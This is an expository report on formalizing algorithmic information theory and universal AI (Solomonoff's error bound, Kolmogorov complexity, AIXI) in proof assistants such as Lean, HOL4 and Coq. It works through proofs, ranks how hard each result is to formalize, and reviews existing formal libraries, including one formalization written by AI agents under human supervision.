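| Machines | Mathlib: program codes, universal evaluator, halting problem. CSLib: resource-bounded Turing machines planned | Prefix and monotone machines; universality by adjunction |
| Universal prior | Mathlib: unique decodability, Kraft's inequality for finite codes | Infinite codes; computable assignment of codewords; a computable list of semimeasures; $M$ and $\xi$ |
| Lower semicomputability | Mathlib: computability for types with numerical codes; evaluator with a search bound | Definitions for real-valued functions, by approximation |
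| Semimeasures | Mathlib: measures and integrals | Semimeasures on strings; the measure $P$ on finite and infinite sequences |
| Environments and value | Mathlib: general probability theory | Semimeasures that depend on actions; discounting; $V$ and $W$ |
| Ties | Mathlib: maxima over finite sets; Lean's axiom of choice | A fixed tie-breaking order; near-optimality for whole policies |

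## Which textbook proofs are easy to formalize and which are hard

The length of a textbook proof is a poor predictor of how hard it is to formalize. Solomonoff's error bound, the central theorem on prediction, is one of the easier results to formalize because its proof hardly involves programs. More basic facts about Kolmogorov complexity can take more work because someone has to construct a program and prove that it works.

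### Solomonoff's error bound, step by step

Suppose a distribution $\mu$ generates a binary sequence, and a mixture $\xi$ includes $\mu$ with weight $w$. Here $x_{<t}$ denotes the symbols before time $t$, and $\mathbf{E}$ denotes the average over sequences drawn from $\mu$. The proof below follows Hutter's 2005 paper on universal priors, simplified to two symbols.

By dominance, $\xi(x) \ge w\,\mu(x)$ for every string $x$, so the ratio $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$ is at most $1/w$. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

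$$D_n := \mathbf{E}\left[\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right] \le \ln \frac{1}{w}$$

The relative entropy $D_n$ over the first $n$ symbols is the expected extra logarithmic loss from predicting with $\xi$ instead of the true distribution $\mu$.

The probability of a string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its symbols, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The total therefore splits into one part for each time step, a fact known as the chain rule:

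$$D_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{E}[d_t], \qquad d_t = \sum_{a \in \{0,1\}} \mu(a \mid x_{<t}) \ln \frac{\mu(a \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

It remains to turn relative entropy into squared error. If $y$ is the true probability of a 0 and $z$ the predicted one, then

$$2(y-z)^2 \le y \ln\frac{y}{z} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-z}$$

To see why, fix $y$ and vary $z$. Both sides are zero at $z = y$. The derivative of the right side minus the left is $(z-y)\left(\frac{1}{z(1-z)} - 4\right)$, and the second factor is never negative because $z(1-z)$ is at most 1/4. So the difference falls until $z$ reaches $y$ and rises afterwards, which means it is never below zero. Applying this at every time step gives the theorem:

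$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\big(\xi(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

For example, a mixture might give weight 1/8 to a fair coin and 7/8 to a coin that always lands heads. If the fair coin is in use, the mixture's first prediction gives heads a probability of 7/8 + 1/16, or about 0.94, instead of the correct 1/2. The first tail rules out the always-heads coin, and every later prediction is exactly right.

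| Toss | Chance of no earlier tail | Predicted probability of heads, if no earlier tail | Average relative entropy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.725 | 0.191 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.967 | 0.512 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.983 | 0.336 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 0.991 | 0.210 | 0.030 |
| All tosses | | | 2.08 | 0.42 |

The relative entropies add up to $\ln 8$, about 2.08, which is the most that dominance allows. The squared errors add up to 0.42, well below the theorem's limit of half that, 1.04. The limit would be the same with a thousand alternatives to the fair coin, as long as the fair coin's weight was 1/8. It also implies that, on average, at most 104 predictions can be wrong by more than 0.1, since each of them adds more than 0.01 to the sum of squared errors.

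### Where computability enters

The proof so far requires a countable class and a positive weight for $\mu$, but it doesn't depend on computability, so $\mu$ itself could be uncomputable. Setting $w = 2^{-K(\mu)}$ turns the right-hand side into the textbook form, $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, and adds only the definition of $K$ and Kraft's inequality. Lean can treat the resulting mixture as a noncomputable function, and the same proof works unchanged.

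Computability matters for two further claims: that the mixture is lower semicomputable, and that Solomonoff's $M$, defined by a machine and coin flips, agrees with it up to a constant factor. Hutter (2003) calls these the hard part in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*. Until a project formalizes them, it has a correct error bound for a mixture but not for the predictor Solomonoff defined.

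Because the mixture is only a semimeasure, its predictions for 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1. The chain rule survives, since a conditional probability is still a ratio of two values of $\xi$. The inequality between relative entropy and squared error needs a small repair. Hand the missing probability to the symbol 1. This leaves the prediction for 0 alone and can only lower the relative entropy, so the inequality for ordinary probabilities still gives the bound. For larger alphabets, Hutter's 2005 proof uses the Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities, and proves directly that

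$$\sum_a \big(\sqrt{y_a} - \sqrt{z_a}\big)^2 \le \sum_a y_a \ln \frac{y_a}{z_a}$$

whenever the $y_a$ add up to 1 and the $z_a$ to at most 1.

Unlike $\xi$, the true distribution $\mu$ must be a measure, or the inequality can fail. If $\mu$ gives each symbol probability 1/4 and $\xi$ gives each 1/2, the right side is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{2}$, which is negative, while the left side is positive. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* remarks in passing that the inequality holds for any two "(semi)measures". This is false as written, but it won't mislead a careful reader because the paper has already required $\mu$ to be a measure. A system that formalized the remark without that requirement would be unable to prove it.

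A few other details take more space in Lean than on paper. A logarithm turns products into sums only for positive numbers, so a formal proof has to handle strings with probability zero under $\mu$ separately. Proving that the error tends to zero with probability one also requires $\mu$ as a measure on infinite sequences and a theorem for exchanging an average with an infinite sum, both of which are standard in probability theory.

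### A ranking of the main results

The ranking below is based on how hard each proof is to formalize once the definitions have been formalized. It does not reflect whether a formal proof already exists.

| Result | What the proof needs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Error and loss bounds for countable mixtures | Elementary probability and calculus | Low |
| AIXI is Pareto optimal | Value as a weighted sum over environments | Low |
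| The self-optimizing theorem | The same, and a limit inside an infinite sum | Low to moderate |
| Invariance, counting and incomputability of $K$ | A universal machine and explicit programs | Moderate |
| A universal semimeasure exists | A program that lists all semimeasures | Moderate to high |
| Levin's coding theorem | A code that a program builds without seeing later requests | High |
| Symmetry of information | The coding theorem, with side information | High |
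| Optimality of AIXItl | Running times, and a proof system defined inside Lean | Very high |

### Bounds that need only probability

Several other prediction theorems reuse the steps in the proof of the error bound. The proof is even shorter if the true sequence $\alpha$ is deterministic. Since $1 - z \le -\ln z$, the total probability that the mixture assigns to wrong symbols is at most $-\ln \xi(\alpha_{1:n})$, which is at most $\ln(1/w)$ by dominance.

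*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* also bounds the loss of a predictor that acts on its forecasts, where each mistake costs something between 0 and 1. Write $L_\mu$ for the expected total loss of the best predictor that knows $\mu$, and $L_\xi$ for that of the corresponding predictor using the mixture. Then

$$\sqrt{L_\xi} \le \sqrt{L_\mu} + \sqrt{2 \ln(1/w)}$$

With $w = 1/8$ and an unavoidable loss of 100, the mixture loses at most about 145.

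Current research also uses these lemmas. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study predictors that only approximate the mixture. They start from the chain rule and the squared-error inequality, which they credit to the 2024 textbook. If the relative entropy between the mixture and its approximation is $\eta$, the approximation's total squared error in environment $\mu$ can be larger by about $\eta/w$. A formal library containing the original lemmas would also cover much of their proof.

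Proofs for continuous families, such as all coins with a bias between 0 and 1, are harder to formalize. Each exact bias has weight zero, so dropping every other term leaves zero. The usual argument instead keeps a small neighbourhood of the true bias, which gives a bound that grows slowly with the length of the data. The 2007 paper states this bound under "some weak regularity conditions" and cites another source for the proof. A formalizer would have to find those conditions and write them out.

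### Results that need explicit programs

The invariance theorem, that changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, follows almost immediately from the definition of universality by adjunction. If $p$ is the shortest program for $x$ on machine $T_i$, then $I(i)\,p$ is a program for $x$ on $U$, longer than $p$ by the fixed length of the codeword $I(i)$. Counting arguments are also short. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$ but only $2^n - 1$ shorter strings, so at least one string of each length has no program shorter than itself.

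The proof that $K$ is uncomputable takes more care, because a formal version has to replace "only a few thousand bits long" with an exact bound. Let $f(m)$ be the first string with complexity greater than $m$. If $K$ were computable, a program for $f(m)$ would need only a description of $m$ and a fixed piece of code. Hence

$$m < K(f(m)) \le K(m) + c \le 2\log_2 m + c'$$

which is false for large $m$. Each inequality on the right needs a program that achieves the stated length. In Lean, this means showing that a function is computable by assembling it from simpler computable functions. It is tedious work, though it seldom requires a new idea.

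To prove that a universal semimeasure exists, a formalizer needs Levin's theorem that a program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures. One proof takes every program that prints rising lower bounds for the values of strings and corrects its output as it runs. At stage $t$, the procedure goes through the strings of length up to $t$, from longest to shortest, and raises each string's value, where necessary, to the sum of the values of its two one-bit extensions. For example, if the bounds are 0.1 for the string 0, 0.2 for 00 and 0 for 01, the value of 0 rises to 0.2. If the value of the empty string is still at most 1, the procedure accepts the new values. Otherwise it keeps the previous ones forever.

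A program that approximates a semimeasure always passes this test, because the raised values never exceed the true ones. Any other program still produces some semimeasure after the correction. The arithmetic is trivial, but a formal proof must show that a single program can correct every program on the list. A mixture with weights $2^{-i}$ is then universal. To get an error bound in terms of $K(\mu)$, the formalizer must instead use the weights $2^{-K(i)}$ and show that a program can approximate them from below.

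Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a universal prefix machine, fed coin flips, halts with output $x$. Levin's coding theorem is that $K(x)$ equals $-\log_2 m(x)$ up to an additive constant. The bound $-\log_2 m(x) \le K(x)$ is easy to prove, since the shortest program for $x$ alone contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to $m(x)$. The other direction is harder because the proof must construct a short program for every probable string, even though no program can compute $m(x)$.

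The solution is to assign codewords as the lower bounds on $m(x)$ rise. Each time the bound for $x$ passes a new power of one half, $2^{-k}$, the procedure reserves a codeword of $k+1$ bits for $x$. If the bound goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3, it passes 1/16, then 1/8, then 1/4, and $x$ receives codewords of 5, 4 and 3 bits. Together these add 1/32 + 1/16 + 1/8, or about 0.22, to the Kraft sum, which is less than 0.3. The codewords for each $x$ never add more than $m(x)$, so the total for all strings is at most 1, as Kraft's inequality requires. The formal proof must establish this bound, construct a code that never revises an earlier codeword, and show that a prefix machine can decode it.

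Symmetry of information depends on the coding theorem. Hutter's 2003 paper on priors gives it as $K(xy) \approx K(y \mid x) + K(x)$, where $K(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ when given $x$. That is enough to motivate the predictor, but a formal statement has to specify the error. The version with a constant error is

$$K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y \mid x, K(x)) + O(1)$$

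and the extra $K(x)$ on the right is essential. The proof gives each $y$ a weight proportional to $2^{K(x)}\,m(x,y)$ and applies a conditional form of the coding theorem to these weights. A program can approximate the weights from below only if it knows $K(x)$, which it cannot compute from $x$. If the program receives only $x$, the error can grow with the logarithm of the length of $x$.

### Results about agents

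AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The proof takes two lines once value is defined. The value of a policy under the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the individual environments. A policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a larger sum, but AIXI already maximizes this sum.

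The self-optimizing theorem concerns long lifetimes. Suppose that, for some class of environments, there is a policy whose average reward per cycle approaches the best possible in every one of them. Then the policy that maximizes value under a mixture of the class does so too. Write $\Delta_\nu(\pi)$ for the average reward per cycle that policy $\pi$ loses in environment $\nu$, compared with the best policy for $\nu$. If $p$ is the best policy for the mixture and $\pi$ is the policy we assumed to exist, then

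$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\, \Delta_\nu(p) \le \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \Delta_\nu(\pi)$$

As the lifetime grows, the right side tends to zero, so every term on the left does too. If the right side is 0.01 and an environment has weight 1/8, then $p$ loses at most 0.08 per cycle in that environment.

This theorem does not apply to AIXI itself, because the class of all computable environments contains pairs of environments in which no single policy does well. For example, going left on the first step might earn a reward of 1 forever in one environment and 0 forever in the other, with the rewards for going right reversed. This is why Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls only "a variant of AIXI" self-optimizing. He adds that the main difficulty is finding a notion of optimality that is strong enough to be interesting but that some agent can still satisfy. Formalizing the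 known proofs would not help with that problem.

AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI, restricted to programs of length at most $l$ that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Its running time is of order $t \cdot 2^l$ per cycle. In the 2005 book, each candidate program proposes an action and estimates the value it will obtain. AIXItl first searches for programs with a formal proof that they never overestimate their value. In each cycle, it follows the program with the highest estimate among these.

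A formalization of the AIXItl theorem would have to define a proof system inside Lean, express statements about running programs in it, and prove that whatever it proves about them is true. The machine model would also have to count steps, which the rest of the theory almost never needs. The theorem covers only programs with a sufficiently short proof that they never overestimate their own expected reward. A faithful statement has to include this condition, although Hutter's 2009 summary describes AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length.

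### A textbook theorem with a gap in its proof

Solomonoff's bound implies that $M$ converges to the true probabilities with probability one, but it can still fail to converge on a set of sequences with total probability zero. The second edition of Li and Vitányi's textbook (1997) stated a stronger result, that the ratio of predicted to true probability tends to 1 on exactly the Martin-Löf random sequences, those that pass every statistical test a program could apply. Levin gave an equivalent definition in terms of $M$, under which a sequence $\omega$ is Martin-Löf random for $\mu$ if there is a constant $c$ such that $M(\omega_{1:n}) \le c\,\mu(\omega_{1:n})$ for all $n$.

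With this definition, the claim looks nearly obvious. Let $R_n$ be the ratio $M(\omega_{1:n})/\mu(\omega_{1:n})$. Randomness keeps $R_n$ below a constant, and dominance keeps it above a positive one. If $R_n$ has a limit, then $R_n/R_{n-1}$ tends to 1, and

$$\frac{R_n}{R_{n-1}} = \frac{M(\omega_n \mid \omega_{<n})}{\mu(\omega_n \mid \omega_{<n})}$$

which is the ratio of the predicted probability to the true one. The published proof assumed that $R_n$ has a limit because it is bounded. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, pointed out that nobody had proved this step, and offered a prize of 128 euros for settling whether $M$ converges on every random sequence.

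Bounded ratios can oscillate. In a simple example from Hutter's 2005 paper, two coins land 1 with probability 1/4 and 3/4, and a mixture gives each a weight of 1/2. On the sequence 010101…, the ratio of the mixture's probability to the first coin's alternates between 1 and 2/3. The mixture's predicted probability of a 1 alternates between 1/2 and 3/8 and never approaches 1/4. A proof of the textbook claim therefore needs more than the fact that $M$ is a mixture that dominates its components. The example does not refute the claim itself, because the sequence is too regular to be Martin-Löf random.

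Hutter and Muchnik, in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (2004), then showed that the claim is false for at least some choices of $M$. They build a sequence $\alpha$ one bit at a time, choosing 0 at position $n$ if $M(\alpha_{<n}0) \le 2^{-n}$ and 1 otherwise. This keeps $M(\alpha_{1:n})$ at or below $2^{-n}$, so $\alpha$ is random for a fair coin. Since a program can approximate $M$ from below, it can also approximate $\alpha$, and its successive approximations to $\alpha$ never move earlier in dictionary order.

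They next define a semimeasure $\nu$ that spreads probability evenly over the sequences that come before $\alpha$ in dictionary order. Wherever the next bit of $\alpha$ is 0, a 1 would put the sequence after $\alpha$, so $\nu$ predicts 0 with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2. Finally they mix $\nu$ with $M$, using weights of 8/9 for $\nu$ and 1/9 for $M$. The mixture still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is universal. But it gives the next bit of $\alpha$ a probability of at least 2/3 at a fixed fraction of all positions, so it does not converge to 1/2.

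In the journal version, *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2007) add a second proof in which an arbitrarily small admixture destroys convergence. They also show that every universal $M$ converges on some sequences that are not random, so the textbook's "exactly" fails in the other direction too. They construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but it is not universal.

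*On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended the failure of convergence to every universal mixture. It left open whether some universal semimeasure that is not a mixture converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences, so the status of the claim depends on which definition of "universal" a formalizer chooses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the corrected result, which is that convergence holds with probability one but not on every Martin-Löf random sequence.

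### What a proof assistant would have caught

Lean would not have accepted the 1997 proof. The standard theorem for showing that a bounded ratio like $R_n$ has a limit, due to Joseph Doob, proves only that the limit exists with probability one. The textbook needed the limit to exist for every random sequence, which does not follow from its existing for almost all sequences. Using `sorry` to fill this gap would have added an entry to the list of axioms the theorem depends on.

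Lean would also have exposed two smaller errors that Hutter found in the same pages. Li and Vitányi concluded that the expected squared error at time $t$ shrinks faster than $1/t$ because the sum of these errors is finite. This doesn't follow, because a sequence that equals $1/\sqrt{t}$ when $t$ is a perfect cube and 0 otherwise has a finite sum but is much larger than $1/t$ at the cubes. They also stated that the ratio of predicted to true probability tends to 1 for any continuation, but this holds only for the continuation that actually occurs. For example, if the true probability of a 1 at time $t$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}t^{-3}$ and a rival hypothesis assigns it $\tfrac{1}{2}t^{-2}$, the mixture's probability of a 1 can exceed the true one by a factor that grows like $t$ along the all-zeros sequence, which has a 45% chance of occurring.

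But Lean would not have shown that the main claim was false. A failed proof attempt looks the same whether the statement is false or just difficult, and refuting this one took a new construction. An AI system working through the 1997 edition would have to consider that the book might be wrong and try to disprove the claim. Otherwise it might replace "every random sequence" with "almost every sequence" and prove a weaker theorem than the one in the book.

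## What has already been machine-checked

Specialists have formalized parts of algorithmic information theory in the proof assistants Isabelle, HOL4, Coq and Lean, and a Lean library released in November 2026 extends to Solomonoff induction. AIXI seems to have no public formalization. Most of the existing projects had one to three contributors, who could choose results that suited their tools. Their experience shows where the effort goes, but it is a poor guide to how much work a whole textbook would take, because that would have to include the awkward theorems too.

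### The basic theorems in HOL4

One of these projects had AIXI as its eventual goal. In *On the Formalisation of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021), Catt and Norrish proved the basic properties of Kolmogorov complexity in HOL4, using definitions that mostly follow Hutter's 2005 book. The paper became a chapter of Catt's doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which Hutter supervised. Catt later co-wrote the 2024 textbook.

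HOL4 already had a universal function based on the λ-calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. Every natural number is the code of one program, and $\Phi(f, x)$ is the result of running program $f$ on input $x$, if it halts. Catt and Norrish preferred this model to Turing machines because programs are easier to write in it and HOL4 can simplify them symbolically. They pack two strings into one input by writing a one for each bit of the first string, then a zero, then the two strings. The pair of 01 and 1 becomes 110011, which is 11, 0, 01 and 1 run together. The leading ones give the length of the first string, which shows where it ends. Encoding a first string $x$ this way takes $2|x| + 1$ bits.

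With this machinery they proved the invariance theorem, the incomputability of complexity, Kraft's inequality and its converse, and a series of inequalities between complexities. They also proved that a specific machine satisfies their definition of universality, which rules out the kind of empty definition that a misprint can produce. Catt reports the size of each part in lines of code:

| Part | Lines |
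|---|---|
| Background facts about strings and numbers | 1,250 |
| Kraft's inequality and its converse | 2,031 |
| Definitions of complexity and the invariance theorem | 254 |
| Incomputability | 528 |
| Inequalities for plain complexity | 822 |
| Inequalities for prefix complexity | 929 |
| Total | 5,814 |

More than a fifth of the code proves background facts that a textbook would take for granted. About a third of the incomputability proof shows only that the length of a number's binary code behaves like a logarithm. Catt found the inequalities the most involved part because each needs an explicit program for a string operation and a proof that the program works. Programs that had to unpack two arguments from one string caused extra trouble. Catt doesn't say how many hours the work took.

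The theorem names suggest somewhat wider coverage than the statements provide. The invariance and incomputability theorems both assume that for every program $f$ there is a string $g$ such that

$$U(g\,x) = \Phi(f, x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

A plain universal machine can satisfy this, but a prefix machine cannot. If $f$ is the program that copies its input, $U$ would have to halt on both $g$ and $g$ followed by a 0, which a prefix machine cannot do because the first program is a prefix of the second. The two theorems, as the thesis states them, therefore apply to plain complexity but not to the prefix complexity that supplies the prior weights. Restricting $f$ to programs with a self-delimiting set of inputs should fix this easily.

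One of the inequalities is also much weaker than its textbook counterpart. Writing $C$ for plain complexity, Catt and Norrish proved

$$C(x, y) \le C(x) + C(y \mid x) + 2|x| + c$$

The usual error term is logarithmic. The $2|x|$ term is large enough to make $C(x)$ redundant, because a program can spell out $x$ in $2|x| + 1$ bits and then run the shortest program for $y$ given $x$. Catt calls the extra term "unfortunate" and leaves the stronger results for prefix complexity to future work. Those include symmetry of information with a constant error, and the harder direction of that proof depends on Levin's coding theorem.

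The HOL4 proof of the converse of Kraft's inequality came closer to what the coding theorem needs. It builds a binary tree and places a codeword of each requested length as far to the left as it will fit, without revising earlier codewords. For requests of 2 bits, 1 bit and 2 bits, in that order, it assigns 00, then 1, then 01. The remaining step was to show that a program in the λ-calculus can carry out this procedure on a computable list of requests.

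The statement for computable lists is the Kraft–Chaitin theorem, which was proved in Isabelle much earlier. *Every Computably Enumerable Random Real Is Provably Computably Enumerable Random* (2008) includes an Isabelle proof to check a key step in a study of what ordinary arithmetic can prove about random real numbers. A proof in one assistant can't be used directly in another, so later projects had to start again.

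### Assuming that every function is computable

Much of the tedious work in HOL4 went into proving that particular functions are computable. *Synthetic Kolmogorov Complexity in Coq* (Forster, Kunze and Lauermann, 2022) avoids this work by assuming that every function from natural numbers to natural numbers has a program that computes it. This assumption can be made without contradiction because Coq's logic is constructive, which means that defining a function ordinarily requires a method for calculating it.

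*A synthetic undecidability proof of Kolmogorov complexity* (Lauermann, 2021) states this assumption, known as Church's thesis, in terms of an interpreter that takes a code, an input and a number of steps, and returns either an output or nothing. Once an output appears, more steps never change it. The axiom is that every function $f$ has a code $c$ such that, on each input $x$, the interpreter returns $f(x)$ after enough steps. Nobody has to specify what the codes look like or how the interpreter runs them.

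Forster and colleagues call a number nonrandom if its complexity is smaller than the number itself. Their main theorem is that a program can list all the nonrandom numbers, but no program can list an infinite set of random ones. So no program can decide which numbers are random, since it could then go through all the numbers and list the random ones. Complexity is therefore uncomputable, because a program that computed it could decide whether a number is random by comparing the number with its complexity.

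Forster and colleagues prove these results for an abstract notion of complexity and then apply them to several definitions from the literature. A UAI project could do the same wherever textbooks define a term differently but the proof needs only what the definitions share. Their proofs also avoid the axiom of choice and the law of excluded middle, which textbook treatments use freely. The work grew out of a bachelor's thesis, so a beginner with expert supervision could evidently do a substantial part of it. The thesis's source files are in Lauermann's *coq-kolmogorov-complexity*.

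A project based on Mathlib could not assume Church's thesis, however. Mathlib relies on the axiom of choice, which lets Lean define the function that equals 1 if program $n$ halts and 0 if it does not. Church's thesis would make this function computable, a contradiction from which Lean could prove any statement. Since the theory of prediction needs Mathlib's measures and integrals, a Lean project has to prove computability one program at a time.

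### From plain complexity to Solomonoff induction in Lean

Work on formalizing Kolmogorov complexity in Lean started late. In an online exchange among Lean users, Kjos-Hanssen and Cilibrasi (2021) discussed a distance measure based on Kolmogorov complexity, and Kjos-Hanssen thought that nobody had formalized the complexity itself. Milovanov announced a Lean library that formalized it in *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity* on 23 February 2026. For plain complexity, the library covered a universal machine, the invariance theorem, basic inequalities, the existence of incompressible strings, and incomputability.

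Alexey Milovanov's library uses Mathlib's partial recursive functions as its model of computation. It represents a machine as a decompressor, a partial function that turns descriptions into strings.

By late June, the library included the objects that Solomonoff's theory is built from. *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, which described the library at the time, lists prefix machines, Kraft's inequality and its converse, lower semicomputable semimeasures, and lemmas about mixtures and dominance. Mathlib lacks most of these. Many of the statements use Mathlib's type of non-negative real numbers extended with infinity. Every infinite sum has a value in this type, so there is no need to prove convergence each time a sum appears.

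According to the June description, the library does not contain a finished theory of the coding theorem, in which complexity equals the negative logarithm of algorithmic probability up to a constant. Many of the results are inequalities up to a constant factor. The description also includes a rule that the library should contain no `sorry` and no axioms of its own.

Further releases followed in September, and the latest is dated 15 November in Lean's package index (Reservoir, *kolmogorov_complexity*, 2026). The library now follows the textbook *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness*, by Alexander Shen, Vladimir Uspensky and Nikolai Vereshchagin, rather than Li and Vitányi's book or either of the UAI books. According to its current description, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, it covers selected results, and a separate table tracks which items of the book are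 included. The selection extends to monotone complexity, algorithmic randomness and information theory.

The list also includes Solomonoff induction and a result on predicting selected bits. The description gives only these names, so "Solomonoff induction" could mean the error bound for an abstract mixture or the much harder one for $M$. A UAI project would have to compare the formal statement with the textbook's before counting the theorem as done.

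The most demanding item on the list is probably a theorem of Milovanov's own, from *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (2026). Call a string random if no plain program shorter than the string produces it. The paper constructs a universal machine for which no program can solve the halting problem in polynomial time, even if it can instantly check whether any given string is random. Earlier work had constructed another universal machine for which a program with this ability can. The result therefore depends on the reference machine, and a formal statement has to say "for some universal machine" in the right place.

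If a program starts with $d$ zeros, the new machine drops them and simulates an ordinary universal machine $V$. This makes the new machine universal, though programs for $V$ need $d$ extra bits to run on it. Milovanov uses the programs that start with 1 to give short descriptions to carefully chosen strings, so that every polynomial-time program gets at least one answer wrong.

The paper appeared in May 2026, and the November release contains a machine-checked proof. The printed proof uses a conditional form of the coding theorem, so a formal proof along the same lines would need some version of the equality that the June description did not yet claim. The result's author also formalized it, and knew which details the printed proof left out.

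The library grew quickly, from the basics in February to a new research theorem in November. It is unclear whether AI contributed, because there is no mention of AI, or of how many hours the work took, in Milovanov's announcement or the two descriptions of the library. The library is strong evidence that Lean can handle this mathematics, but it doesn't help us judge whether an AI system could have written it.

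### Corrections to printed proofs

The same library formalizes several other research papers, and in three cases the formal version had to depart from the printed one. The first case concerns Milovanov's own theorems, published in 2024, about a predictor that works with one hypothesis at a time. After seeing a string $x$, it selects the computable measure $Q$ with the lowest score

$$3K(Q) - \log_2 Q(x)$$

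and predicts with that. The first term penalizes complicated hypotheses and the second penalizes hypotheses that fit badly. Suppose that the only candidates are a fair coin of complexity 5 and a coin of complexity 7 that always lands heads. After $n$ heads their scores are $15 + n$ and 21, so the predictor switches to the second coin at the seventh head. A single tail would give that coin an infinite score and rule it out for good.

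Lean has checked that, for every computable source, this predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities on all of the source's random sequences. The 1997 edition of Li and Vitányi's textbook claimed the same kind of convergence for a different predictor, $M$, but Hutter and Muchnik showed that it can fail. The library also contains a counterexample to a lemma in Milovanov's printed proof. The convergence theorem still holds, but the polynomial error bounds for certain classes of hypotheses had to be corrected.

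The remaining cases involve other people's papers. A 2014 proof about reductions to random strings appeared to have a gap, so the library uses a modified construction. According to the library's description, the proof's authors have not confirmed the problem. For a set of results connecting Kolmogorov complexity with dynamical systems, the library follows a corrected plan and gives counterexamples to the published claims that are false.

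### Neighbouring theories, and one formalization written by AI

Another Lean project, *IcTheory*, concerns incremental compression, which describes a string by finding one regularity at a time and then compressing what is left. The project builds its own foundations, including a universal machine, prefix complexity and tools for symmetry of information. It covers much of the underlying paper but has not completed Theorem 3.3. According to the project's status page, the remaining obstacle is a gap between the shortest description by a plain program and the shortest by a self-delimiting program. In written proofs, mathematicians often treat the two as interchangeable up to a logarithmic term, but a formal proof has to justify each exchange.

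AI wrote the formalization in a closely related case, Vanessa Kosoy's work on tractable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity. Some of these substitutes come with a polynomial-time predictor whose number of mistakes grows with the complexity of the sequence. One substitute, the zipline complexity, measures how efficiently a word can be built by interleaving smaller ones. For example, interleaving abc, AB and 1234 gives aA1bB2c, stopping when AB runs out. Another, the arithmetic repetition complexity, counts the steps needed to build the word by writing single letters and copying from one evenly spaced set of positions to another.

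Kosoy proved that for words of length $n$ the second measure exceeds the first by at most a factor of order $n^{1/3}$, and asked whether this bound was the best possible. Mayer (2026) proved in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* that the correct exponent is 1/4. For a word of 10,000 letters, this lowers the bound on the factor from about 97 to 20.

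AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the constructions and proofs, drafted the paper, wrote the Lean code and reviewed one another's work. Mayer chose the questions, selected among the results, reviewed the proofs and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The formalization covers every numbered definition, statement and proof step in the paper's own argument, except some comparisons that rest on other publications.

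Mayer's division of labour would suit a UAI project, because a human expert checked exactly the parts that Lean's kernel cannot. But the mathematics is easier to formalize than UAI's. Its objects are finite words and finite graphs, so the agents did not have to formalize semimeasures or prove that functions are computable. The agents also wrote both the paper and the code, so they could adjust either to fit the other, whereas the text of a published textbook is fixed.

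Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean* formalizes results about reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from rewards. The main results include some on linear temporal-difference learning, a method that estimates future reward by repeatedly moving each state's estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. Zhang organized the library like Mathlib so that parts of it can be moved there easily.

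Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, but in AIXI's environments it can depend on the whole history, and the environment may stop without warning. Some general lemmas about random sequences and discounted rewards might be reused for UAI, but the definitions of environment and value could not.

### What is missing

Work on AIXI may exist in places that are hard to find. *AI-assisted formal mathematics projects*, a collection of Lean code and related tools, includes a broad library called Mettapedia. Mettapedia's summary mentions a formal version of Knuth and Skilling's foundations of inference, which derive the rules of probability from symmetries, but does not mention AIXI. The maintainers search the code for `sorry` to find gaps, so a file with a promising name might still contain unfinished proofs.

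With that caveat, no one appears to have formalized any of the theory of agents, not even the definitions of environment, policy and value. For AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, Milovanov's library provides machines with limited resources. But the library's incompleteness theorems use an abstract description of a formal system, whereas AIXItl needs an actual proof system that a program can search.

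The table shows how far the work had reached by December 2026.

| Textbook result | Proof assistant | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance theorem | HOL4, Coq, Lean | Proved, in HOL4 for plain complexity only |
| Incomputability of complexity | HOL4, Coq, Lean | Proved, in HOL4 for plain complexity only |
| Existence of incompressible strings | Lean | Proved |
| Kraft's inequality and its converse | HOL4, Lean | Proved; Isabelle also has the Kraft–Chaitin theorem |
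| Universal semimeasures | Lean | Lemmas on mixtures and dominance proved |
| Levin's coding theorem | Lean | Full equality not claimed in June; some form probably in place by November |
| Symmetry of information | HOL4, Lean | Weak upper bound in HOL4; supporting tools in Lean |
| Solomonoff induction | Lean | Listed as formalized; statement needs comparison with the UAI textbooks |
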